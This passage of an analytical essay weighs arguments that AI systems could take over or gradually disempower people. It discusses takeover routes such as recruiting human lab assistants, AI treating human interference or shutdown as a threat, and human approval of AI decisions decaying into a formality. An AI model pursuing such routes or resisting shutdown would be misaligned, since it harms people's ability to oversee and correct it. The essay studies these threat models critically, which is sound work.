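Yudkowsky and Soares go further and suggest that a superintelligent system might not need robots, because a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory could be enough. This claim is unsupported unless one already accepts Bostrom's premise that sufficient ability overcomes practical obstacles. They also attribute the belief that AI is stuck in a box to a failure of imagination. This doesn't answer the sceptics, who could imagine many ways out of the box and still doubt that any would work.

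Amodei considers AI's lack of a body the best counterargument to the possibility of a takeover, but he doesn't think it succeeds. He points to robots, and he also questions whether control requires a physical presence, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. His argument is sound for giving instructions but weaker for lasting control, because the gang leaders who gave orders from prison had people outside who could punish anyone who disobeyed.

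### Whether people lose what AI systems gain

Even if all three steps succeed, people would not necessarily lose power. Bales distinguishes the power to do things from power over others, and AI systems could become able to do far more without reducing what people can do.

To say what people might lose, Bales distinguishes three outcomes:

- **Domination** means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who directs the players with their consent and for their good has power over them without dominating them.
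- **Incapacitation** means that people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter.
- **Disenfranchisement** means that humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

One can happen without the others. In one of Bales's examples, AI systems build a civilisation across the galaxy and leave people in charge of the Earth. People could still live well there, but they would have a say in almost nothing that happened.

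How much people lose depends partly on the AI systems' goals. A system whose only goal is to give advice on a share purchase within the next minute would gain nothing from controlling a country. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever, might treat even slight human interference as a threat. Bales regards it as an open question whether AI systems will have such far-reaching goals.

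Whether AI systems would take lasting control of people also depends on how capable the systems are. A system must be strong enough to overpower people, but a much stronger one may not need their work or face any threat from them, and so may have no reason to control them. Bales calls the range in between the Goldilocks zone, and it may not exist. People would not necessarily be safe outside that range, since a system could take the resources they live on without controlling them. Within it, using force would be risky because people would probably retaliate and try to shut the system down. The system might get the same labour through trade at less risk.

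Bales ends with ten claims that bear on whether people would be radically disempowered. Someone who gave each claim a probability of 80% and treated them as independent might multiply the probabilities and get 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But Bales says that disempowerment could happen without all ten being true, and would not be certain even if they were, so the product could be too low or too high. He concludes that the case is fairly strong if one accepts what Bostrom and Yudkowsky assume, but that the arguments for those assumptions are still speculative. That seems right, especially about the second step.

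### Handing power over gradually

One of Bales's ten claims is that people will voluntarily give AI systems a great deal of power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) build a separate argument on this idea. Their argument does not depend on a hostile system, secret preparations or a sudden jump in ability.

One argument is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. People also have some direct control through voting and choosing what to buy. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, even if it doesn't care about them. If AI systems did most of the work and the government taxed the companies that ran them, that reason would fade, although elections might continue as before.

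Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area would then spread to others. Companies that no longer needed many workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and AI-produced media could change what voters want. People normally use politics to correct the economy, or public opinion to correct politics, and both remedies would weaken at the same time.

Influence might become lasting control without an AI system persuading or threatening anyone. As a small-scale example, suppose a company lets its AI agent recommend which invoices to pay, then approve small ones, then approve all of them. Each change works well and saves money. Ten years later, the accounts clerks have gone and nobody remembers how to run the payments by hand. The managers can still switch the agent off, but they don't, because they couldn't pay their suppliers the next morning.

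This route also fits Patel's view of power better than a takeover does. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, and doesn't expect a single AI system to outthink the world. Robots could arrive the same way, with factories, farms and armies each buying the machines that do the job most cheaply.

One objection is that people decide on every handover of work to AI systems and could refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Wladawsky-Berger quotes, expect a growing share of people's jobs to consist of working with AI and controlling it. But they accept that if a person has to approve every decision an AI system makes, the approval usually becomes a formality or the company loses out to a less careful competitor. They put their hopes in other kinds of oversight, which would have to be cheap enough for companies to keep, or required of every company by law, as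 maintaining aircraft is for airlines. A company can't easily refuse to hand over work on its own. A country can make all its companies refuse, but it would be under some pressure not to if other countries let their companies hand over work.

It is less clear who would hold the power afterwards. It might be the owners of the AI companies, in which case a few people would control the rest, or it might be nobody, as with the forgotten server that went on sending threats after the electricity company closed. Lasting control requires someone or something to exercise it, so a gradual handover could leave most people with little influence without giving any AI system control over them. But if a system with aims of its own appeared later, it would already have money to manage, machines to run and people who depended on it too much to switch it off.
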